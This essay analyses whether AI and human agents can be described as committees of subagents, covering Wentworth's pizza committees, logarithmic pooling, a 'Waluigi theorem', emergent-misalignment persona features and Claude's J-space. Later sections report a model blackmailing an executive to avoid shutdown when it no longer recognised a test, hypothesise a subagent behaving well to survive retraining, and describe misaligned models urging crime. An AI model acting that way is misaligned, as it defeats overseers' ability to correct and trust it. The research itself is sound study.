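The result changes if the pair has an opponent. Suppose an outsider tries to guess both players' coins, and can foresee any definite choice but not the result of a toss. The pair wins if she gets either coin wrong. If both players make definite choices, they always lose. If one tosses, they win half the time, and if both toss, they win three-quarters of the time. Tossing both coins is now the single best option for the pair, so by the model's definition the pair has a purpose.

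The same two players have the same coins and options in both versions, so whether they make up a larger agent depends on who else is in the game.

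## When one agent can be redescribed as several

Harsanyi's theorem describes what a single agent formed from several must look like. We can also start with one agent and ask whether several smaller ones would have behaved in the same way. For many agents they would, but this gives the subagent claim less support than it seems to, because many different sets of smaller agents would match the behavior equally well, and so would mechanisms that contain no agents.

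### A committee that has to agree

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth imagines someone choosing among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and both toppings together. This person prefers any topping to none, and both toppings to one. Between pepperoni and mushroom, they keep whichever they already have.

This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would swap pepperoni for mushroom if someone added a penny, and this person would still refuse. Ranking the pizzas as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both would contradict none of the person's preferences, but neither would a ranking with pepperoni and mushroom reversed. Either ranking would include a preference that the person doesn't have.

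Wentworth describes the person as a committee of two, which accepts a swap only if neither member loses by it. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we plot the pizzas on a graph, cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both at (1, 1). The committee accepts a swap that moves up, right or both, and refuses any swap that moves down or left. The pepperoni member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom because it moves left, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse because it moves down.

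A committee of this kind exists for any finite set of options, as long as the person's preferences don't form a cycle. It has one member for each complete ranking that contradicts none of those preferences. If the person prefers B to A, every member ranks B higher, so the committee agrees to change from A to B. If the person has no preference between them, at least one member ranks A higher and at least one ranks B higher, so some member vetoes a change in either direction.

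This method often produces more members than necessary. The smallest number that will do is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the four pizzas. If we add olives as a third topping, and the person still never gives up a topping they have, the order dimension is three. One member for each topping is clearly enough, but it takes an argument to show that two members are too few:

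1. The person won't swap a pepperoni pizza for one with mushrooms and olives, so some member must rank pepperoni alone above that pair. Likewise, some member must rank mushroom alone above pepperoni and olives, and some member must rank olives alone above pepperoni and mushrooms.
2. With only two members, one of them must do two of these jobs. Suppose that this member ranks pepperoni above mushrooms with olives, and mushroom above pepperoni with olives.
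3. The person always accepts an extra topping, so the same member can't rank mushrooms with olives below mushroom alone, or pepperoni with olives below pepperoni alone.
4. The member therefore ranks pepperoni above mushrooms with olives, which is at least as good as mushroom, which is above pepperoni with olives, which is at least as good as pepperoni. That puts pepperoni above itself, which is impossible.

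When preferences have a simple structure, a small committee can summarise them. Twenty members, one for each of twenty toppings, can represent someone's preferences among more than a million pizzas. Less regular preferences can need far more members, and a large enough committee is no simpler than a list of the preferences.

### Choices that depend on history

Committees can also describe agents whose choices depend on how they got to where they are. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences conflict only if New York is a single option. *Why Subagents?* splits it into two, "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia". The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so has no preference between them. A committee can represent this missing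 preference in the same way as the one between pepperoni and mushroom.

Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the hidden history is the distribution of wealth between the traders. Suppose tea and coffee each cost $1 a packet, and a market has two traders, one who buys only tea and one who buys only coffee. If the tea drinker has $80 and the coffee drinker has $20, the market buys 80 packets of tea and 20 of coffee. If earlier trading had left them with the opposite amounts, it would buy 20 packets of tea and 80 of coffee. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so a single buyer with one firm ranking of these baskets would buy the same basket both times.

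The market has no preference between the two distributions of wealth, because neither trader would agree to give the other $60. The committee members here are real people with separate accounts, and each could take their money to another market, so we can identify them without the theorem.

### Why a matching committee may not exist

Wentworth then applies the argument to people. Their choices often depend on their history, so he suggests that a committee describes them better than a single utility function does. He takes this as a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain many subagents that negotiate over what to do. If a future AI system could read someone's values from a brain scan, he would bet on it finding several optimisers with different goals rather than a single optimiser.

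The argument doesn't support that bet, because it concerns only which swaps a person accepts, and different committees can accept exactly the same swaps. If we apply the general method to the four pizzas, we get two members who each like both toppings but disagree about which is better, instead of the pepperoni member and the mushroom member. Cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (2, 1), mushroom at (1, 2) and both at (3, 3). This committee and the original one give the same answer to every swap, so the person's choices can't reveal which committee is inside, if either is.

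A short computer program can make the same choices with the rule "accept a pizza if it has every topping the current one has". Its checklist has two items, and either one can block a swap. Treating the items as agents with their own goals wouldn't help anyone predict what the program will do.

If nobody offers payments, we don't need the checklist. A single score of 0 for cheese, 1 for either topping and 2 for both produces the same choices, as long as the person declines swaps that don't raise the score. The person shows a real gap in their preferences, rather than indifference, only if they turn down an extra penny to swap one topping for the other.

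The decision procedure also matters more than the members do. If the mushroom member could retaliate by throwing away the pepperoni whenever it had no mushrooms, the same two members would go from pepperoni to plain cheese, which the original committee would never do. Under majority rule, three members can keep switching among the same options, as in Condorcet's paradox. So knowing that a mind consists of subagents helps us very little in predicting its behaviour unless we also know how the subagents make decisions.

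Wentworth replies to this kind of objection that evolution should favour real committees. If every member of a committee has a consistent ranking, the committee can't lose resources through a series of swaps that returns it to where it started, because every swap leaves all the members at least as well off. If a mutation changes one member's preferences, the committee still avoids this waste. He thinks most changes to other designs would make them waste resources. He therefore conjectures that systems rarely evolve to behave like committees without also being structured like them.

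This is a reasonable argument for separate vetoes, but it doesn't show that anything with goals must have them. A mutation that adds or removes an item on the checklist also leaves a program that never takes a loss just to end up where it started. Wentworth's argument covers only choices whose results are certain, and he described extending it to gambles as a wide-open problem. Members could also agree to give up some of their vetoes, as in *Why Not Subagents?*.

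### Agents as probability distributions

A second way of splitting agents does include uncertainty. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. It borrows the idea that a goal is a kind of prediction from active inference, so an agent that wants a cat on its lap assigns a high probability to having one there. A language model fits this description easily, because at each step it produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

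They measure how good an outcome is for an agent by the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to it. They chose this measure because pretraining rewards a language model for assigning a high log-probability to the text that actually comes next.

To combine several agents, they multiply the agents' probabilities, each raised to a weight, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

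P(*o*) = P₁(*o*)^*w*₁ × P₂(*o*)^*w*₂ × … × Pₙ(*o*)^*w*ₙ ÷ *Z*

The weights add up to one, and *Z* is the rescaling constant. This method, called logarithmic pooling, amounts to taking a weighted average of the agents' log-probabilities, so it resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. It also matches how most neural networks produce their answers. The last layer gives each possible output a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are the sum of contributions from several parts of the network, the final distribution is a logarithmic pool of the distributions that those parts would give.

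The welfare gap of an agent *i* measures whether the pool is better for it than its own distribution:

Δᵢ = Σ P(*o*) × log Pᵢ(*o*) − Σ Pᵢ(*o*) × log Pᵢ(*o*)

The first sum is the agent's average welfare if the pool determines the outcome, and the second is its average welfare if its own distribution does. If the first is larger, the agent gains by joining.

Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing a film, and their preferences have equal weight. Both like comedies best. Alice also likes horror films and can hardly bear musicals, while Bob likes musicals and can hardly bear horror films.

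| Film | Alice | Bob | Logarithmic pool | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.953 | 0.7 |
| Horror | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.15 |
| Musical | 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.024 | 0.15 |

For comedy, the square root of 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.7. For each of the other films, the square root of 0.299 × 0.001 is about 0.0173. The three results add up to about 0.735, and dividing each by this total gives the pool in the table. Alice's average welfare is −0.618 under her own distribution and −0.531 under the pool, so she gains about 0.087, and by symmetry Bob gains the same amount. Each of them nearly rules out the other's second choice, so pooling moves almost all of the probability on their second choices to comedy, which they both like best.

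### When everyone can gain

This can't happen with only two possible outcomes. Suppose Alice gives comedy 0.8 and horror 0.2, while Bob gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The pool gives comedy about 0.62 and horror about 0.38. Alice loses about 0.249 and Bob loses about 0.089, because the pool gives less to each person's favourite than that person does.

Lee and colleagues prove that two different agents can never both gain in such a case. If *x*ᵢ is the probability that agent *i* gives to the first outcome, and *x* is the pool's probability, the welfare gap simplifies to

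Δᵢ = (*x* − *x*ᵢ) × log(*x*ᵢ ÷ (1 − *x*ᵢ))

With two outcomes, an agent gains only if the pool gives its favourite a higher probability than the agent does, but the pool's probability always lies between those of the two agents. If they have different favourites, the pool gives each agent's favourite a lower probability than that agent does, so both lose. If they have the same favourite, the pool gives it a lower probability than the more confident agent does, so that agent loses. But with three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which everyone gains.

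Taking a simple average of the distributions (linear pooling) never works, however many outcomes there are. In the example with three films, the average gives musicals a probability of 0.15, and Alice loses about 0.85. A simple average is equivalent to drawing lots for who decides, so half the time Bob chooses and may well pick a musical. The general proof uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Averaging different distributions makes them more spread out, and Lee and colleagues show that the weighted sum of the welfare gaps must then be negative, which means somebody loses.

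Some groups of agents can't all gain from logarithmic pooling either, whatever their weights. Suppose three friends each give probability 0.98 to a different film and 0.01 to each of the other two. Each friend's average welfare depends only on how likely their favourite is under the pool, and they gain only if that probability is above 0.98. At most one film can have a probability of 0.98 or more, so at least two of the friends always lose. With equal weights, each film gets a probability of one third, and each friend's average welfare falls by about 2.96.

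The welfare gap is an odd measure of whether an agent has a reason to join a group, because it compares the pool with the agent's own distribution, which is usually not the one the agent would like best. Alice would be better off by her own measure if comedy were certain. Even without Bob, she could square her probabilities and rescale them, which would raise the probability of comedy to about 0.846 and gain her about 0.130, more than she gets from the pool. Lee and colleagues use the same fact in one of their proofs. The comparison could still be informative, since a part of a mind may have no way to act alone, but it doesn't show that the part needs its partners.

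Filan's objection to active inference, that predicting something isn't the same as wanting it, also applies to this measure. By this measure, a forecaster who puts the chance of a flood at 90 per cent would be better off if the flood were certain.

### Gains that do not reach the parts

We would like a theory that is supposed to hold at every scale to let us split Alice again. Logarithmic pooling passes the first test, because the group's distribution stays the same if we replace Alice with two parts that pool to her distribution and divide her weight between them.

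But Alice's parts may not share her gain. Suppose she consists of two parts with equal weight. The first mostly wants horror, with probabilities of 0.189 for comedy, 0.808 for horror and 0.003 for musicals. The second strongly prefers comedy, with probabilities of 0.959, 0.041 and 0.0001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each genre, taking square roots and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives Alice's distribution. When she joins Bob, Alice gains 0.087, but the first part loses about 1.23 and the second about 0.15.

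Lee and colleagues prove that such splits exist for any group in which everyone gains. They compare this to a person whose aims fit those of a productive group, but whose desire for sleep doesn't. So even if every member of a group gains, we can't infer that the parts of each member do too. Two firms, for example, might both benefit from a merger that harms a department in each. The result also means that mutual gain can't be what holds agents together at every scale, unless some further condition rules out splits like Alice's.

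### The Waluigi theorem

Lee and colleagues apply their model to the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a hero in Nintendo's games. The effect is that after developers train a language model to have a trait such as helpfulness, users may find it easier to get the opposite behaviour out of it, often by asking it to play a role.

In the model, Luigi is a benevolent component of the pool. A component counts as opposed to Luigi if it tends to give a higher log-probability than usual to outcomes where Luigi's is lower than usual. Training raises Luigi's weight while a limit keeps the pool as a whole close to where it was. Developers often impose a similar limit in practice by penalising an AI model during later training for moving too far from its original behaviour.

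Suppose a reply can only be kind or hostile. A component's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of a kind reply to its probability of a hostile one. The pool's log-odds are then the weighted average of the components' log-odds.

| Component | Log-odds of a kind reply | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Waluigi | −2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

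The old pool has log-odds of 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, or about a 55 per cent chance of a kind reply. Raising Luigi's weight to 0.4 adds 0.2 to the log-odds. Raising Waluigi's weight to 0.3 cancels this and keeps the pool where it was, with the neutral component's weight falling by 0.2 to offset the two increases.

The theorem extends this to any number of outcomes and components. For each component, subtract the average log-probability from the log-probability of each outcome, so that the results show which outcomes the component favours. Call these results *v*(*o*). The size of *v*, written ‖*v*‖, is the square root of Σ P(*o*) × *v*(*o*)². The overlap between Luigi and Waluigi is Σ P(*o*) × *v*_L(*o*) × *v*_W(*o*), which is negative because they are opposed. Suppose that Luigi's weight rises by δ, that the pool's log-probabilities can change by a total size of at most ε, and that Waluigi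 is the only opposed component. For small changes, and if no component on Luigi's side loses weight, then approximately

rise in Waluigi's weight ≥ (δ × ‖*v*_L‖² − ε × ‖*v*_L‖) ÷ |overlap|

The right-hand side is positive whenever ε is smaller than δ × ‖*v*_L‖, that is, when the limit allows less change than Luigi's rise alone would cause.

The conclusion depends heavily on these conditions. Lee and colleagues' special case assumes that neither Luigi's allies nor neutral components lose weight. Taken literally, that can't happen, because the weights always add up to one, so Luigi and Waluigi can't both gain unless something else loses. The result still holds if the component that loses weight is exactly neutral towards Luigi, like the one in the middle row of the table. If the pool contains an ally of Luigi's, cutting the ally's weight can cancel the change instead, and Waluigi's weight need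 not rise. The general version of the theorem includes a term for this.

The theorem depends mainly on the limit on total change. In the table, moving 0.1 of the weight from the neutral component to Luigi, with nothing else changed, raises the chance of a kind reply to about 60 per cent and leaves Waluigi at 0.2. Moving it from Waluigi instead raises the chance to about 65 per cent. The theorem applies only to the extent that developers prevent the model's behaviour from changing, but they train a model to be helpful because they want its behaviour to change. It also assumes that training changes only the components' weights, whereas real training could change Waluigi itself.

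A rise in Waluigi's weight also doesn't make the model more hostile in the situation the theorem describes, because the limit keeps the overall distribution nearly the same. The Waluigi effect occurs later, when a user writes a different prompt. Explaining it would require a further assumption about how prompts shift the weights, perhaps that a hostile role-play multiplies whatever weight Waluigi already has.

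Lee and colleagues then prove that developers can reduce the chance of bad outcomes more by first bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it than by strengthening Luigi alone. In their model, developers can change the pool only in directions that its components supply, and Waluigi adds a new direction. If the existing directions allow a reduction of 0.3 units and the independent direction Waluigi adds allows 0.4, the two together allow √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 units for the same total change. So the theorem shows that an extra control is useful if it does something the existing controls can't. But it doesn't count the change needed to bring Waluigi out, and Waluigi gives no advantage if the existing components already supply the same direction.

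Lee and colleagues don't test any of this on a trained model. They warn that the analysis is a theoretical baseline and doesn't identify a mechanism in any particular system. They describe "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for parts of a probability model. The components in their analysis need not correspond to a circuit in the network or to anything a person could interpret.

### A split always exists

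Another of their theorems makes this caution necessary. It applies to any distribution that gives every outcome a nonzero probability. For any number of components and any choice of weights with at least two above zero, there are components that pool to exactly that distribution, all different from one another and from the original.

In the proof, all the components but one can be chosen freely, and the last is set to correct for the others. With two components of equal weight, one can be any distribution Q that gives every outcome a positive probability. The other is then proportional to P² ÷ Q, because multiplying it by Q and taking the square root gives back P.

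A fair die has such a split. Suppose one component is a die loaded towards six, which gives six a probability of 0.5 and every other number 0.1. The other component must then give six about 0.038 and every other number about 0.192. Pooled with equal weights, the two loaded dice produce a fair one. Any other loaded die would have worked as the first component. Nobody would conclude that a fair die contains two gamblers, even though we could describe the components as a gambler who loves sixes and a gambler who hates them.

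The same is true of a language model. If it gives a possible next token a score of 6, we can split that score into 4 + 2, 5 + 1 or 10 − 4. Similarly, we can write the model as Luigi plus Waluigi plus a remainder, but we can also write it as a pirate plus an accountant plus a different remainder. Being able to write it the first way is therefore no evidence that the model contains Luigi or Waluigi.

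This is a stronger objection than the one to Wentworth's committees. A split into distributions requires only that nothing has a probability of zero, whereas Wentworth's method requires preferences that don't go round in circles. Finding a committee therefore shows that the agent is consistent in that respect.

### What could make one split the right one

We could accept only splits in which every component gains. This requirement excludes every split of the fair die, because Lee and colleagues prove that no agent can gain by joining a pool that gives every outcome the same probability. Under a mild condition, the requirement also excludes splits into near-copies of the original.

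But more than one split meets the condition. Suppose we replace Alice and Bob with two people who give comedy 0.8, their second choice 0.198 and their least favourite 0.002. Their pool is also about (0.953, 0.024, 0.024), and each of them gains about 0.11. Once we have one split in which everyone gains, we have infinitely many, because we can change one component very slightly and adjust another to compensate. If the changes are small enough, everyone still gains. The condition doesn't require any agents either, since a spinner that lands on three colours with the same probabilities as the film pool also meets it.

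Requiring components to work in many situations isn't enough by itself to identify the real ones either. A film night gives us one distribution, while a language model gives one for every text, so a Luigi that is really there should help to explain them all. But suppose that Q is a model trained only on cookery books. For every text, we can divide P² by Q and rescale, and the result pools with Q to give the original model P exactly. This second component, however, must contain all the information in the original model, plus a correction for everything the cookery model gets wrong.

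That suggests we should instead require the components together to be simpler than an equally accurate description of the whole. The twenty members who stand in for a million pizzas meet this condition, but the cookery model and its remainder don't. A simple split should also let us predict how the system will behave in cases we didn't use to find the split. This is close to Dennett's standard for calling something an agent.

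Even a simple way of splitting a model into characters may have equally simple alternatives. Suppose that across many prompts a model behaves like a mixture of Luigi and Waluigi, with Luigi's weight varying between 0.3 and 0.7. We could replace them with two milder characters, one that is 80 per cent Luigi and 20 per cent Waluigi, and one with the proportions reversed. A prompt that gave Luigi a weight of 0.7 now gives the first character five-sixths and the second one-sixth. Both descriptions fit all these prompts. Only a prompt that pushed Luigi's weight above 0.8 or below 0.2 would distinguish them, because the milder pair can't match those weights.

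We can settle some of these cases by intervening on the parts. The two pizza committees agree about every swap while they are intact, but they would respond differently if we removed the member who prefers mushroom. In the first committee, the remaining member cares only about pepperoni and will let us swap a mushroom pizza for a plain one. In the second, the remaining member also likes mushrooms, though less than pepperoni, and will refuse.

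Removing parts can't distinguish the first committee from the checklist, because deleting "mushroom" from the list has the same effect as removing the mushroom member. We can tell them apart by checking whether the part does anything besides block swaps. If the pizzeria ran out of mushrooms and the shop next door had some, a member who wanted mushrooms and knew about the shop would suggest going there, but a checklist item would not. A Luigi inside a language model would need to pass both kinds of test. Strengthening or removing it should change the model's replies as the split predicts, including on new prompts, and it should find new ways to reach its goal when the usual ones are blocked.

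## Evidence for agent-like parts inside trained models

Researchers can now strengthen, remove or swap parts of a language model while it runs, so experiments can help answer whether a model contains subagents. Several recent experiments have found parts that strongly influence what a model does. This doesn't show that those parts are agents, since a bent axle also strongly influences where a car goes.

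### Three tests for a subagent

Three tests help to tell a subagent from a tendency or a tool:

- Goal: the part works towards some outcome in varied situations, even when the rest of the system is working towards something else.
- Information: the part acts on information that the rest of the system lacks or isn't using.
- Adaptation: if a change elsewhere stops the part's usual behaviour from producing the outcome, the part finds another way to produce it.

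A car with a bent axle drifts to the left on every journey, but the axle passes none of these tests. A navigation app has its own map and finds a new route when a road closes, so it passes the tests of information and adaptation. It fails the goal test because it will give directions to any destination. A passenger who wants to go to the beach passes all three. If the driver heads for the office, she will object, and if that fails, she might claim the office is shut.

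A part could fail the information test and still be an agent, but it would have nothing to misreport.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal criterion for agency based on adaptation. Roughly, agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

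The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips to the opposite side with probability 0.75, left becomes the better choice, with a chance of 0.7. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to left meets the criterion.

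This criterion is hard to apply to trained models. Kenton and colleagues note that an existing thermostat won't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. They therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. Training in a different environment would produce different behaviour, but the finished system usually can't adapt to a new one.

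If we include the training process when we test for subagents, nearly every useful part of a network will pass, because training would have adjusted it had its effects been different. The test is informative only if it checks whether the part adapts while the finished model is running. The part must also have some way to detect the change, as the mouse does, because a part that doesn't adapt may just have failed to detect it.

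*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the criterion for depending on how the modeller draws the causal diagram. The same mouse counts as an agent if the diagram has separate variables for how the mouse decides and how the ice behaves, but not otherwise. The paper proposes a graded measure based on how well one can predict behaviour by assuming a goal. This measure fits Dennett's definition better and allows a part of a model to be slightly goal-directed.

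### Features that switch on a villain

The best-known candidates for subagents come from research on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code makes it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They wrote 6,000 user requests in each subject with the help of GPT-4o, trained copies of the model on incorrect answers, and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

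To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity. They proceeded as follows:

1. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
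2. They "steered" the original model with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity at every token.
3. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of the answers coherent.

One of the ten, which they call the toxic persona feature, had an especially strong effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained copies. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for four models with public weights. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. A search of a million web documents for the origins of these features found recurring stories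 about villains and domination.

These features are more plausibly real parts than the Luigi and Waluigi that anyone can write into a probability distribution, because changing them changes the model's behavior in the predicted direction. But none of the experiments shows that a feature has a goal. Steering adds the same direction whatever the user has asked, and the rest of the network turns it into a bank robbery in one answer and bad medical advice in another. A feature could affect behavior without having a goal, just as alcohol makes some people more aggressive the more they drink.

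One could reply that the subagent is the character, not the feature. Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, by rewarding it for bad answers. Its reasoning then sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", whereas the original model's reasoning often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. A character like this can have goals and adapt its plans to the situation, but it uses the whole model's knowledge and skills. Similarly, an actor who plays Hamlet one night and Macbeth the next is still one agent. The characters would be subagents only if they were active at the same time, with separate aims or information.

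Wang and colleagues also found that about 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. If the villain were a subagent that could adapt to protect its influence, we might expect it to resist retraining more strongly. This is only weak evidence against a subagent, because a clever one could produce the same result by behaving well during retraining and on the test prompts.

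### Voices in reasoning text

Reasoning models are a more natural place to look for agent-like parts. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models reason better because their text resembles a conversation among people with different personalities and expertise. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary chat models, and had another AI model judge the reasoning. After adjustment for text length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and about 21 points more likely to shift perspective.

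In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge identified seven perspectives, including one that suggested new wordings and one that objected to adding "deep-seated" because the phrase wasn't in the original. In a chemistry problem, the judge identified five, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions.

Kim and colleagues checked the judge against 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number (0.86), and when there were two speakers it attributed 82 per cent of the words correctly. But every debate had at least two speakers. The check shows that the judge can tell different people apart, but it doesn't test whether the judge can recognise one person thinking aloud. The judge might easily count someone who says "Wait,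 that can't be right" while adding up a bill as two speakers.

The conversational style seems to help. In the Countdown game, players combine given numbers to reach a target, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Kim and colleagues steered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 with a feature that is active on exclamations such as "Oh!" in conversation. The model's accuracy on 1,024 Countdown problems rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to 23.8 per cent. The exclamation feature also made the model check its results and abandon failed approaches more often, which would help a lone reasoner as much as a group.

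In another experiment, a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, was trained on the same game and rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent over 250 steps. Its output also began to include self-questioning and conflicting views, although nothing rewarded this. By step 120, the judge identified two characters in the text, which used "we" to refer to them.

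Models trained first on written dialogues also learned faster than models trained first on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps, the dialogue-trained models had an accuracy of about 38 per cent, against 28 per cent for the monologue-trained models. The gap was larger with another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, at 40 per cent against 18 per cent after 150 steps.

The voices come closest to passing the goal test in the rewriting task, where one favours vivid language and another favours fidelity. But both are working on the same task, and a single careful writer weighs the same two considerations. The voices do worse on the information test, because the model produces each new token from all the text so far. Every voice therefore has access to what the others have written, and nothing in the experiments suggests that any voice has information the others lack.

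None of these experiments tested whether a particular voice adapts. One could suppress the voice that objects to "deep-seated" whenever it raises the point directly, then see whether it tries to keep the word out by other means, such as proposing a wording that leaves no room for it. In Qwen's training, shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. This is consistent with a habit that training keeps only while it helps.

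Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Their accuracy results hold either way, but there would be subagents only in the first case.

### A shared workspace

Some of the best evidence that a model is unified comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average across 1,000 texts. These directions make up what they call the J-space.

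The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but much of the model's reasoning depends on it. When the model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the J-space, although it isn't in the prompt or the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of 50 such problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

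The same swap can affect many tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as if several parts of the network were using the same information. In a wider test of 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace in a leading theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that mostly work separately, and a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

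A workspace like this could be evidence against subagents. It holds only a few ideas at a time. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the workspace held about six at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. A new topic quickly replaces the old one. To influence the model's deliberate reasoning, a subagent would therefore have to compete for a small space that the other parts can read, which makes it harder to pursue a private plan.

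Training a model to act as an assistant also seems to make the assistant's point of view dominant in this space. Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude with an earlier version trained only to predict text. They gave both models a message from a user who said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain was gone. Before the message ended, the assistant's J-space contained "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the earlier version's contained "pain" and "feels" at the same point.

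But a workspace could also be how subagents coordinate. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, explain in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the workspace evolved to let largely independent processors share their expertise. On that account, it is useful because the system has separate parts. A model with one workspace could therefore still contain many subagents, just as a parliament has many members even though it has one chamber and only one member speaks at a time.

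But the processors in the theory do jobs such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and controlling movement, and the theory doesn't require them to want anything. Gurnee and colleagues also don't claim to have found separate processors in Claude. A workspace is therefore compatible with one agent, many subagents or a collection of tools.

### What happens outside the workspace

More than 90% of the variation in the model's activity lies outside the J-space, so parts of the model could have their own information. Gurnee and colleagues found a clear case when they gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

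Whatever continues the text must still have the information that the passage is in Spanish, even while the reasoning that answers questions treats it as French. It therefore passes the information test, as does the process that decides when to start a new line. That process tracks the character count, which doesn't appear in the J-space unless a question requires it.

Neither process shows signs of a goal that conflicts with the rest of the model. The process that writes Spanish didn't try to correct the false report or change its behavior in response to the swap, so it is more like a reflex than an agent that disagrees.

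A more suggestive result comes from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then forced it to begin an answer with the option it had rejected. Immediately after, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, much more so than in the version without assistant training. In 88 per cent of cases, Claude still went on to argue for the option it had rejected.

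Claude as a whole had already expressed the preference behind its unvoiced objection, so the objection is no evidence of a subagent with a separate goal. A lawyer who argues for a client she thinks is guilty also has a thought she doesn't voice. The objection usually had no further effect, so there was also no adaptation to observe. A subagent that cared about animal welfare might have weakened the argument for cheap food or added a warning at the end.

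In another experiment, Claude read emails showing that it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, and often remarked that the situation was a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" from the J-space, it mentioned a test far less often and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. This is more simply explained by a single agent that acts differently when it doesn't realise someone is testing it than by an honest part that had been holding back a ruthless one.

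### Learned planners

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the concept of a mesa-optimiser, a learned component that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Training searches for a network that scores well, and they worried that the network might learn to run its own search for something other than what training rewarded. A mesa-optimiser is a subagent only if it is part of a larger agent. If it is the whole trained network, it is one agent with an unintended goal.

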